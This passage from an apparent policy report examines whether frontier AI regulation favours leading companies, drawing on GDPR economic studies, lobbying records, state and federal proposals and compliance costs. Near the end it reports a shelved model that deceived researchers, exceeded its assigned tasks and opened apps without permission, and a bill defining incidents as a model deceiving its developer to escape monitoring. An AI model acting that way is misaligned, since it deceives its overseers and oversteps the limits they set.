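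*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), a revised version by a partly different team, adds a third comparison, between industries that depend heavily on data and industries that don't. If 2018 was a bad year for European start-ups in general, both kinds of industry should have suffered. In data-heavy industries, funding rounds with American but no European investors fell by 19.2% relative to other industries. This is better evidence that the privacy law mattered, but it covers a smaller group of deals than the original 26% estimate.

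None of these estimates shows a permanent loss. The fall was largest in the first six months, and Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment*, report that only some of the effects continued in 2019, when their data end. The 26% figure is a fall in the number of deals, not in the money invested, and nobody has shown that it lasted into the 2020s. People nevertheless quote it as if it described the years since. For example, *GDPR Reduced EU VC Investment in Technology 26 Percent* (2025), by the technology think tank ITIF, presents it as the fall in venture investment since the EU enacted the law.

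The sums were also small compared with the European economy. Venture investment in the EU averaged about 0.2% of GDP a year over the past decade, so a 26% fall in the money invested would come to about 0.05% of GDP. The long-run cost could be greater, because a few start-ups grow into very large companies, and American investors bring contacts and experience as well as money.

### Apps that closed and apps that never opened

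Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) found much larger changes in Google's app store. For *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, they collected quarterly data on 4.1 million apps between 2016 and 2019. The number of available apps was 2.8 million at the end of 2017 and fell by almost a million within a year. About 100,000 apps had been leaving each quarter, but 600,000 left in the quarter when GDPR enforcement began. The number of new apps fell by 47%.

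The apps that left had only about 3.3% of total usage, so consumers lost little. The missing new apps could matter more, because developers can't easily predict which apps will succeed. Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps reaching 100,000 installations fell by 40%, nearly as much as the number of new apps overall. If the law had discouraged only bad ideas, the number of successful apps should have fallen much less.

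They then used a model of how people choose apps to estimate the long-run loss. When they removed 47% of the apps at random, consumer surplus, the value people get from apps beyond what they pay, fell by 32%. The loss would reach this size only after many years, once every app from before the GDPR had disappeared, and only if the number of new apps stayed 47% lower.

Google was also removing apps from its store at the time. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) point out that Google announced minimum technical standards for apps in December 2017 and later removed apps that developers had not updated. The store lost 116,654 apps on a single day in March 2018, almost two months before GDPR enforcement began. Apple had been removing old apps for years and carried out no comparable purge in 2018, and the number of apps in its store barely changed that spring.

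Janßen and colleagues looked for a comparison group but did not find one. In the year after the GDPR, 42% of apps by EU developers disappeared, compared with 38% to 50% of apps by developers in Israel, India, Japan, Korea, Russia and Taiwan. They take this as a sign that the law affected developers everywhere, but the rates would also be similar if Google's purge caused most of the departures. Apps that asked for sensitive data were about twice as likely to leave within a quarter, but Google was also removing apps that collected such data without a privacy policy.

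The fall in new apps is harder to attribute to Google, because new apps on Apple's store also fell by about half. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in 11 said they had decided not to launch an app they had already built. But new apps were already becoming rarer on both stores before the law took effect in May 2018. Developers may have been anticipating the law, or easy ideas for apps may have been running out.

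In 2021 Apple began to require apps to ask permission before tracking users across other companies' apps and websites. Google did not, which allows a cleaner comparison than the GDPR does. *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?* (Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues, 2023, last revised June 2026) compared the two stores over the 18 months around the change. Fewer new apps appeared on Apple's store for a while, but the number on sale soon recovered, and developers did not leave in larger numbers. New apps did better than established ones. Developers had faced a serious loss of advertising data and mostly adapted, but Apple's rule was much narrower than the GDPR and carried no fines, so this doesn't prove that the GDPR was harmless.

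### Google's gain among web companies

Most websites rely on outside companies, or vendors, to sell advertising, count visitors or show videos. Under the GDPR, a site that shares visitors' data with a careless vendor may be breaking the law. For *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg scanned more than 27,000 popular websites 14 times in 2018, using a connection that appeared to come from France.

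The Herfindahl–Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding up the squares of companies' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. For four companies with 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If the smallest closes and the others divide its customers in proportion to their size, the index rises to about 3,580.

| | Just before enforcement | One week after | End of 2018 |
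|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors per website | 14.5 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| Advertising vendors per website | 4.4 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Concentration, all vendors | 146 | 171 | 146 |
| Concentration, advertising vendors | 348 | 436 | 367 |

Websites dropped about 15% of their vendors almost at once, mostly small ones. When a site that used both Google's advertising service and a competitor's dropped one of them, it kept Google's 98.9% of the time. Without Google and Facebook, concentration among the remaining vendors would have fallen slightly. Overall concentration rose about as much on sites without a tool for requesting visitors' consent as on sites with one. It therefore seems to have risen because of the websites' choice of vendors, not because visitors were more willing to trust a famous company with their data.

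By the end of the year, the overall effect had disappeared, though advertising was still about 6% more concentrated than before. Johnson and colleagues trust the one-week result most, because they had no comparison group and had scanned the sites only once before enforcement. The number of vendors per site had been growing by about 6% a year, so without the GDPR it might have reached 15 by December. If so, sites were still using about 3% fewer vendors than they otherwise would have.

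Weak enforcement may explain part of the recovery. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until December 2020, when the French authority fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million. By autumn, websites that had dropped vendors out of caution in May could see that nobody had punished the sites that kept theirs.

Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, in *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, also found that most vendors lost market share while Google gained it. They followed more than 110,000 websites from 12 months before enforcement to six months after, so they could see earlier trends that Johnson and colleagues could not. But they measured the law's side effects abroad, because their data show what a visitor from the United States would have encountered, and the GDPR does not protect such visitors. The published version, *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (2022),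 reports that even websites outside the law's reach reduced their ties to vendors, and that less popular sites did so the most. Six months of data after enforcement can't show whether Google kept its gain.

Neither team observed prices. Google's larger share may have come with higher prices, or websites may have paid the same as before for a vendor they thought was safer.

### Compliance costs by company size

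Fixed compliance costs burden the smallest companies most, but the pattern is more complicated in American data on all regulation combined. In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi and Zhang (2022) estimated the share of each company's wage bill spent on compliance work. They combined records of occupations at individual workplaces with descriptions of the tasks in each occupation. For example, all of a compliance officer's salary might count, but only a small part of an engineer's.

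*The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) estimates that compliance cost between 1.34% and 3.33% of the average wage bill from 2002 to 2014, depending on how broadly compliance work is defined. It estimates that the total for 2014 was at least $239 billion.

The share of wages that companies spend on regulatory compliance rises with size up to about 500 employees and then falls. Trebbi and Zhang report in the journal version of *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* that this share is about 47% larger at companies of about 500 people than at the smallest companies. If the smallest companies spend 1.3% of wages on compliance, a company of 500 would spend about 1.9%. With a wage bill of $30 million, that is $570,000 a year, compared with $390,000 at the 1.3% rate.

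Exemptions for small companies and economies of scale in large ones would together leave mid-sized companies with the heaviest burden. These companies have outgrown the exemptions but are still too small to spread the cost of compliance over a large business. If AI rules follow the same pattern, they will burden growing challengers more than start-ups or the largest companies.

The measure leaves out work that companies hire others to do, and small companies probably rely more on outside lawyers and accountants. The gap may not be large, because in a brief for the Cato Institute the researchers cite surveys in which outside advisers account for 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing. A more serious limitation is that payroll data cover only companies that exist, so they miss any business that a rule discouraged someone from starting.

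### Regulation, lobbying and the decline of new companies

Germán Gutiérrez and Thomas Philippon looked for those missing businesses using Tobin's Q, the market value of companies divided by the cost of replacing their assets. If replacing the assets of an industry's companies would cost $100 million and investors value the companies at $150 million, Q is 1.5. A high Q should attract new companies, because a newcomer could buy the same assets for $100 million and hope to be worth $150 million.

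Until the late 1990s, more new companies entered American industries where companies' market value was high relative to the cost of replacing their assets. That connection then disappeared. In *The Failure of Free Entry*, Gutiérrez and Philippon (2019) found that regulation and lobbying could explain the change, but a bigger technological advantage for large companies could not. More regulation was associated with fewer new companies and slower growth of small companies relative to large ones, particularly in industries that spent heavily on lobbying. In a Cato Institute brief, they add that large increases in regulation after 2000 were usually followed by higher profits for established companies.

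This is the best statistical support for the second objection, since it links regulation, lobbying and the leaders' profits across the whole economy. But it doesn't show that regulation caused the decline. Congress tends to regulate industries that are already large, profitable or in trouble, and big companies in concentrated industries can afford more lobbying. For example, banks faced many new rules after the 2008 crisis, and their profits would have recovered from the crash anyway. An average across industries also combines rules like the trucking licences, which existed largely to keep competitors out, with rules that cut pollution while reducing competition only modestly.

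Gutiérrez, Jones and Philippon estimate that higher entry costs and the weaker competition that followed have reduced American consumption by 5 to 10%. The estimate comes from a model of the whole economy and covers all entry costs, not only those due to regulation. Philippon writes in NBER's *The Economics and Politics of Market Concentration* that "we do not know for sure" whether rising concentration since 2000 reflects efficient companies or companies that profit from political favours.

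### What carries over to frontier AI

The GDPR applies even to a two-person start-up with a mailing list, whereas a law on frontier AI might cover fewer than ten companies. The costs of complying with a frontier law would therefore fall mostly on large companies instead of small ones. This makes the 30% fall in deals for the youngest European ventures a poor guide to what would happen to AI start-ups exempt from such a law. The figure would be more relevant to a law that covered every company using AI.

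Regulation could still harm exempt start-ups indirectly. Many European ventures depended on large platforms to tell them how to comply, and the platforms often announced their plans only around the day enforcement began. A start-up whose product runs on Claude or ChatGPT would similarly depend on when Anthropic or OpenAI could release a new model. A regulator could therefore reduce the harm by publishing clear rules and deadlines early.

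Regulation might also help the leading companies by making them seem legally safer to customers. Websites preferred Google to other web vendors partly for this reason, not because the law charged its competitors more. A hospital or bank might likewise choose a developer whose models the government had tested, even if the law exempted smaller developers from testing. The smaller developers would then save money but lose customers. They could avoid losing them if they were allowed to take the same tests voluntarily at a low price.

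A law on frontier AI might also have more lasting effects than the GDPR, because companies would find it harder to ignore. European regulators had to police millions of websites, and most national authorities said they lacked the staff or money to do their job. A few evaluators inside each AI company could notice a breach within days. Decarolis and Firullo conclude from the GDPR that a law's economic effects depend as much on how authorities enforce it as on its provisions. So the vendor market's recovery by December 2018 is weak evidence that an AI market would recover as quickly.

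The investment figures are the hardest to apply to AI. Venture investors can easily move their money to companies in other countries, and American ones did pull back from Europe. But the cloud companies behind most AI data centres have customers to serve whatever happens to the next model. Jia, Jin and Wagman warn that their results are difficult to generalise even to other privacy laws. They also conclude that each country may gain investment by keeping its own rules lax, even if all countries would be better off with strict ones. This lesson fits AI closely, and it supports both the worry about one country slowing alone and the case for an international agreement.

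Nearly all of these studies measure the economic losses from regulation but not the harm it prevents. Janßen and colleagues did find that the share of new apps asking for sensitive data fell from about 50% to 44%, though part of that fall continued an earlier trend. Their estimate of a 32% loss to consumers leaves out the value of the privacy people gained. If users valued that privacy highly enough, the law could have made them better off even with half as many new apps.

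The omission matters more for AI because the potential harm is much larger. Suppose a frontier law reduced all American venture investment by 26%, which is very pessimistic for a law that covers a handful of companies. Venture investment is about 0.7% of GDP, so the loss would be about $60 billion a year, or $180 billion if each dollar would have created three dollars of value. Government agencies' figures imply that American lives are worth $4,400 trillion in total. The law would therefore be worth the $180 billion if it lowered the yearly chance of a disaster that killed everyone by about 1 in 24,000. No before-and-after study could detect a change that small, so estimates of the benefit have to come from research on the models themselves.

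## What AI companies have asked governments for, and who would bear the cost

The leading AI companies have asked governments for different things, and some have changed their positions. OpenAI called for licensing in 2023 but opposed it by 2025. Anthropic has backed increasingly strict rules, most of which exempt small developers. Meta and Google have mostly wanted lighter rules. So whether the companies are seeking protection from competitors depends on the rule, who supported it and who would have paid for it.

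### Licensing and the European AI Act

In May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license work on AI models above a certain level of capability and revoke the licences of companies that broke its safety rules. He did not say where the threshold should be, but he wanted to exempt small companies and open-source projects below it.

OpenAI would have been among the first to need a licence because two months earlier it had released GPT-4, the most capable model then on sale. It could still have gained if the law had let existing models stay on the market while newer competitors waited for approval. Philip Morris got a similar advantage from the 2009 tobacco law.

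In Europe, OpenAI lobbied for lighter rules while the European Union was drafting its AI Act, which puts strict duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. In a 2022 white paper, which TIME published in June 2023, OpenAI told EU officials that its GPT-3 model was not high-risk in itself, although customers could use it for high-risk purposes. On that reading, OpenAI's customers, many of them much smaller companies, would have had to comply. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) cites the white paper as a recent example of regulatory capture. If so, it was corrosive capture, in which companies get rules weakened.

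OpenAI did not get everything it wanted, because the final Act also puts duties on developers of general-purpose models. Mistral, a French start-up that publishes open-weight models, had also lobbied against those duties, so some of the opposition came from outside the largest companies.

By May 2025 Altman no longer supported licensing. He told senators it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before a company could release a powerful model.

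### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 1047 was the first serious American attempt to regulate frontier models. It would have required developers to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. It would also have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to check who their customers were.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Elon Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then wrote in August 2024 that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says he had mixed feelings about the bill. Anthropic had learned from its own safety policy that low-value requirements could take up nearly all of its compliance work.

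SB 1047 exempted small developers by covering only the largest and most expensive models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because of this exemption. He argued that smaller models might prove just as dangerous.

A year later he signed SB 53, a much lighter law. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who report dangers. Anthropic was the only major AI company to back the bill openly, according to the news site The Decoder. The site also mentions reports that OpenAI had tried to put legal pressure on the bill's supporters.

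CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by a Washington think tank, gives most of the thresholds below.

| Law or proposal | Developers covered by the main duties | Outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, strictest tier (2024) | Those with models trained on at least 10^25 operations, or models that the European AI Office designates | Not in the Act; a voluntary code requires it, with exceptions |
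| SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Those with models above 10^26 operations that cost at least $100 million to train | Required |
| SB 53 (2025) | Those with models above 10^26 operations and at least $500 million in yearly revenue | Optional |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Same as SB 53 | Optional |
| Anthropic's federal proposal (2026) | Those with models above 10^25 operations, and either more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly research spending | Required |

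Few companies meet these conditions. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10^26 operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, and about 15 between 10^25 and 10^26. The true numbers are probably higher, because developers rarely publish the figures. Anthropic treats itself as covered by SB 53 and published a plan for complying in December 2025, although none of the three models was its own, so the law doesn't seem to burden only its competitors.

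Industry opposition changed these laws. Legislators added a requirement for outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it. The first version of the RAISE Act also had this requirement, but it met fierce opposition and the final version left it out. Illinois kept the requirement in SB 315, which Amodei says Anthropic helped pass. CSIS finds that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones whose requirements resemble what companies already do became law.

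### Sacks's accusation and Anthropic's reply

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made the best-known accusation of regulatory capture on 14 October 2025. He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He was answering a post by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, who called the attack "perplexing", The Decoder reported.

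The company's full reply came a week later from Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He made three main points:

- SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue. Anthropic supported that exemption to protect start-ups, and had proposed an early version of it.
- Tens of thousands of start-ups use Claude, so harming them would make no sense for Anthropic.
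- Anthropic would prefer a single federal standard, but AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress.

The exemption is a good answer to the claim about start-ups. Anthropic's revenue was running at $7 billion a year, so it was asking for a rule that it would have to obey and most of its challengers would not. The point about customers is weaker, because it explains why Anthropic would not want to harm start-ups that build products on Claude, but not why it would avoid harming those that train competing models.

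Sacks also exaggerated Anthropic's influence. State legislators have introduced hundreds of AI bills on many subjects in the past few years, and Amodei names only three state laws that Anthropic helped to pass. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, Sacks would also need to show that Anthropic had moved a law away from the public interest. SB 53 became weaker on its way through the legislature, but Anthropic wrote in its endorsement that it wanted the bill to require more detail about safety tests.

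Others besides Trump's allies share this suspicion. The business site Quartz read Amodei's January 2026 essay on the dangers of AI as partly a sales pitch, because it presented Anthropic as the one company openly worrying about the technology while Anthropic raced to sell it.

Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026 and said that an agency for AI would be like the DMV, the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Amodei answered that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Kahn (2026) sided mostly with Amodei in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, pointing out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules, even though large chains probably find the rules easier to follow. But restaurants are cheap to open, while training one AI model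 can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so the comparison is weak evidence about the AI industry.

When Amodei called for pacing in September, Sacks again spoke of regulatory capture. President Trump described almost the opposite danger, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy" (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*).

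### The campaign to override state laws

OpenAI asked the White House in March 2025 to override state AI laws. That July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. Anthropic had opposed the ban because it included no federal rules to replace the state ones. In December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 his administration asked Congress for a light national law to replace the state laws it considered cumbersome.

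There is a reasonable case for a single national law, because a company with customers in 50 states may have to follow 50 sets of rules. But small companies would save money mostly from overriding state laws on the use of AI, such as rules about hiring software. SB 53 and the RAISE Act already exempt small developers from their main requirements, so overriding those two laws would mainly save the largest companies money.

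AI companies and their executives have spent heavily on this dispute. Leading the Future, a political fund that favours light national rules, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its main donors included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. Meta put about $65 million into its own funds for state elections. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. That group has other donors, but the known funding for lighter rules was several times larger.

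This fits what researchers heard from experts two years earlier. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed 17 specialists in AI policy from universities, government and civil society. The experts worried mainly that capture would leave the United States with weak rules on AI or none. They most often described these kinds of influence:

| Kind of influence | What companies do | Experts who mentioned it |
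|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer debate towards some problems and away from others | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby legislators directly | 13 |
| Academic capture | Direct research, or promote particular researchers | 10 |
| Information management | Share or withhold what only they know | 9 |

These impressions come from a small group with no industry representatives. But the researchers also cite a count showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI more than doubled in 2023, and that industry organisations hired 85% of them. The researchers add that some companies accuse others of capture because doing so serves their own interests.

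Although it argues against central AI regulation, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* says technology companies have been remarkably unlikely to lobby for barriers to entry in recent decades. It adds that large companies have often used existing rules to their advantage.

### The proposals of June 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic published plans for federal regulation eight days apart in June 2026. Both plans rely on outside evaluators, but the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a model's release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block a release.

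Amodei's model is the way the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft. In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) would require the companies it covers to:

1. test their models for the four risks that Amodei named, from cyberattacks to automated research;
2. publish a report on those risks at least every six months;
3. give an independent evaluator access to their best models and unredacted reports, and let the evaluator publish its criticisms;
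4. report serious incidents within 15 days;
5. certify every year that they have followed their own safety plans, with penalties that rise with worldwide revenue.

Anthropic is less definite about blocking models and offers several options. In one, an agency could bar a company from releasing further models if an evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe, and in extreme cases could restrict models already in use. The agency could not act on its own view of the risk, and it might have to ask a court first. These limits would protect developers from arbitrary decisions but make the regulator weaker than the FAA.

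The threshold would exempt nearly all start-ups, but a new company with no revenue and a research budget of $1.5 billion would have to comply once it trained a large enough model.

Anthropic also opposed any federal override of state laws unless Congress passed rules at least as strong as the strongest in its own proposal. Even under such rules, compliance would not protect a company from lawsuits. A company seeking easy protection would probably have asked for a weak federal law that replaced the state laws and limited companies' liability.

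*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), a House bill of July 2026, defines a critical safety incident to include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. The wording is very close to Anthropic's proposal from the month before, and critics might cite it as a sign of the company's influence. Both texts follow SB 53, which California passed in 2025. Similar wording is a reason to look at how a bill came about, but it doesn't prove that a company wrote it.

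Other politicians wanted less. President Trump's June order invited companies to give the government access to their models up to 30 days before release. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would make access compulsory but would not require companies to get approval or fix problems the testers found, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*.

### Open-weight competitors

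Anthropic's proposal would not apply to a start-up below the threshold, but publishers of open-weight models may be more serious rivals than such start-ups. Users of open-weight models pay only for the computing power to run them. AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best one, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. A rule that kept such models out of the United States would be worth a great deal to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

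In July, Moonshot released an earlier version, Kimi K3, and reports appeared that officials were considering restrictions. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others then signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Google and OpenAI added their names the following weekend, but Anthropic did not sign, according to Quartz (2026). Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described Anthropic as alone in defending the closed-model business that Google and OpenAI also depend on.

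Signing was not necessarily a sacrifice. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and OpenAI and Google publish some open-weight models themselves.

Amodei replied that Anthropic had never asked for a ban on open-weight models. He conceded that banning American businesses from using them would protect American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal. He also said a ban would not stop terrorists or hostile governments. He proposed tighter controls on chip exports to China, action against companies that train on the outputs of American models, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

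Those tests would probably be harder for open-weight models to pass. If a closed model can help someone make a biological weapon, its developer can add a filter, watch for suspicious users or withdraw the model. Users of an open-weight model can remove the filter, and its publisher cannot recall the copies, so the publisher would have to take the dangerous ability out of the model itself before release. Anthropic and the research company AE Studio have worked on training methods that might make this easier.

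This is the part of Anthropic's programme that most resembles raising rivals' costs. It would still serve the public if the danger is real, because making a dangerous model free doesn't reduce the harm it can do. The test would become a barrier to competition if it failed open-weight models for risks they don't pose, or for risks the regulator accepts in closed models.

The choice of threshold also matters. Moonshot published enough about Kimi K2, its 2025 model, to estimate how much computation it took. A standard approximation multiplies the parameters the model uses for each word or part of a word (32 billion) by the amount of text in pretraining (15.5 trillion such pieces) and by six:

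6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion = about 3 × 10^24 operations

That is less than a third of the 10^25 threshold in Anthropic's June framework, so the framework would have exempted Kimi K2 regardless of its capabilities. Amodei's July proposal to test every "sufficiently capable" model could cover a model like it. The July proposal protects better against dangerous models, but it also gives critics more reason to be suspicious because it covers more of Anthropic's competitors.

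American publishers might bear most of the burden. Congress could stop Meta or Amazon from releasing an untested model, but not a Chinese company from publishing one in China. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work. Courts may also limit what Congress can do. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) says that Supreme Court rulings have left the government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that export controls can still help, but only at certain points, because developers lose control of a model once they publish it.

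### What different rules would cost

The main instruments under discussion would burden different companies:

| Instrument | Main cost | Small developers | Open-weight competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing or approval before release | Sales lost while waiting | Exempt under Altman's and Anthropic's proposals | Heavy for capable models, since publishers can't fix or recall them later |
| Outside audits | Fees and staff time | Exempt in most proposals | Same fees as closed developers, often with less revenue to pay them |
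| Embedded evaluators | Staff time and the risk of leaks | Exempt if the rule covers only frontier companies | Little effect on publishers behind the frontier |
| Liability for harm | Damages and insurance | Usually not exempt | Possible claims over uses that the publisher can't monitor |
| Limits on open-weight release | Loss of a cheap way to reach users | Heavy for those that publish or build on open-weight models | Direct and heavy; closed developers gain |
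| Speed limits | Later income from better models | Exempt if the rule covers only frontier companies | A gain, if they can keep working while the leaders wait |

Published estimates of compliance costs are rare and mostly concern paperwork. In 2025 Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, used AI models to estimate that complying with an early version of the RAISE Act would take roughly 1,100 to 2,800 hours in the first year. At $150 an hour, that comes to between $165,000 and $420,000, or less than 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million.

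A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that, under the EU AI Act, a company selling a high-risk system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality-management system, if it did not already have one, and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. A start-up with €1 million in annual revenue would spend a fifth to a third of that revenue on the setup alone. Unlike SB 53, this part of the Act could therefore shut out small companies.

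Embedded evaluators would cost more than paperwork, but still little relative to the leading companies' revenue. Suppose a company had to pay for ten evaluators at $500,000 each. The $5 million total would be 1% of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, but less than 0.01% for Anthropic, whose revenue was running at about $65 billion a year in August 2026, according to Kahn. A threshold would protect small companies from this disadvantage, but developers just above it would still face it.

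Delays would probably cost the leading companies far more than fees would. If a new model would have raised Anthropic's revenue by 10%, each month of waiting for approval would cost it about $540 million. A regulator with too few testers could therefore do more damage than one that requires expensive paperwork, so Sacks's worry about queues is reasonable. A queue would help the leading companies only if their competitors had to wait longer.

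Unlike the other instruments, liability costs a company money only if its product does harm. It also costs rich companies more. If an accident causes $10 billion in damage, Google can pay in full, but a start-up with $50 million would go bankrupt and leave victims without compensation for the rest. Liability therefore gives small developers less reason to be careful, which is one argument for testing their most dangerous models in advance.

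Of the companies' requests, speed limits least fit the charge of regulatory capture. Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days is almost as long as the three-month lead over open-weight models. If the rule did not cover open-weight developers and they kept up their pace, a single wait could use up most of that lead. A company that cared only about market share would be taking a large risk by asking for this rule alone. It would make more sense for such a company to also ask for restrictions on open-weight models.

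### When the leaders paid

On 10 June 2026, Anthropic proposed that the government should be able to block dangerous models. Two days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from using its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could comply only by turning both models off for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

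The order gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but said the method had revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

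The withdrawal probably did little lasting damage, since Anthropic's revenue kept growing over the summer. In May that revenue was running at $47 billion a year, or about $2.4 billion over 19 days. Anthropic can have lost only part of that, because customers could still use its other models. It still lost revenue, though, and OpenAI and Google could have gained customers from the withdrawal.

If Anthropic's warnings were meant to get the government to restrain its competitors, they backfired. Words about risk, regulation and restrictions made up five in every 1,000 that Anthropic published in 2026, about eight times OpenAI's rate, according to a Financial Times analysis in Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026). Critics said the warnings had helped bring on the export ban.

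Anthropic kept its position, saying in the same statement that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and open legal process. Sincere concern would explain this, but so would self-interest, because a company hurt by a sudden order has good reason to want predictable rules. Two weeks later OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to customers vetted by the government, and said this should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that some in the industry by then wanted to return to the kind of regulation they had under President Biden.

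OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is different because no government required it. The company confirmed on 28 September that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In tests, the model had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had expected it to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

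OpenAI gave up a product while its competitors could still sell theirs, so it cannot have been trying to raise their costs. But the decision may have been good business. Few companies would pay for an agent that opens their applications without permission, and a serious accident could have led to enormous lawsuits. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks before and replaced the shelved model with GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so it lost perhaps a month or two of sales. The episode shows that a leading company will accept a moderate financial loss for safety, or for its reputation, even when no rule binds its rivals.

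### Safeguards against capture

Congress could make frontier regulation harder for the leading companies to exploit while keeping most of its benefits. The simplest protection is a well-chosen threshold for which developers the law covers. A threshold based only on size would miss dangerous models from small companies, and one based only on capability may burden a university. Anthropic suggests starting with thresholds for computation and money, reviewing them every year, and perhaps adding a test of capability later. If the law covered small developers and open-weight publishers, the government could test their models for free and charge large companies in proportion to revenue, as the FDA does with tobacco companies.

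Evaluators also need to be independent of the companies they examine. A developer that chooses and pays its own evaluator will be tempted to pick a lenient one. Anthropic's framework suggests that the government rate evaluators, assign the best ones to companies at random, and pay them from a common fund. Government testers would also be useful, since the FAA's dependence on Boeing's employees helped a dangerous aircraft pass certification.

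Good testers are expensive, however, because AI companies pay far more than governments do. In a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, von Knebel warns that regulators who rely on companies for their knowledge become easy to capture. Borrowing staff from the industry builds expertise, but those staff may return to the industry afterwards. Wei and colleagues recommend better pay for regulators, stronger conflict-of-interest rules and research money that does not come from AI companies.

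Secret rules make all of this harder. The Trump administration reportedly finished its framework for reviewing frontier models in early August 2026 but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In October it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who had access to it (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). The legal group Protect Democracy has sued for information about the framework, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen 2026).

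A company whose chief executive can call the White House has a large advantage under a system like this, whatever the officials intend. A public law would reduce that advantage if it applied the same tests to all equally capable models and let developers appeal to a court.

Congress could also give the law an expiry date. Trucking regulation lasted 45 years partly because its opponents had to win a majority to repeal it. If it had expired after ten years, the truckers would have had to win a new vote to keep it. But an expiry date would also help companies that want no rules, since they could block the renewal. AI companies have so far spent more on weakening rules than on strengthening them. Congress could limit this risk by making the duty to test dangerous models permanent and letting only the parts most open to abuse expire, such as the licensing of evaluators and any restrictions on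 open-weight models.

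## Whether AI companies may agree to slow down under competition law

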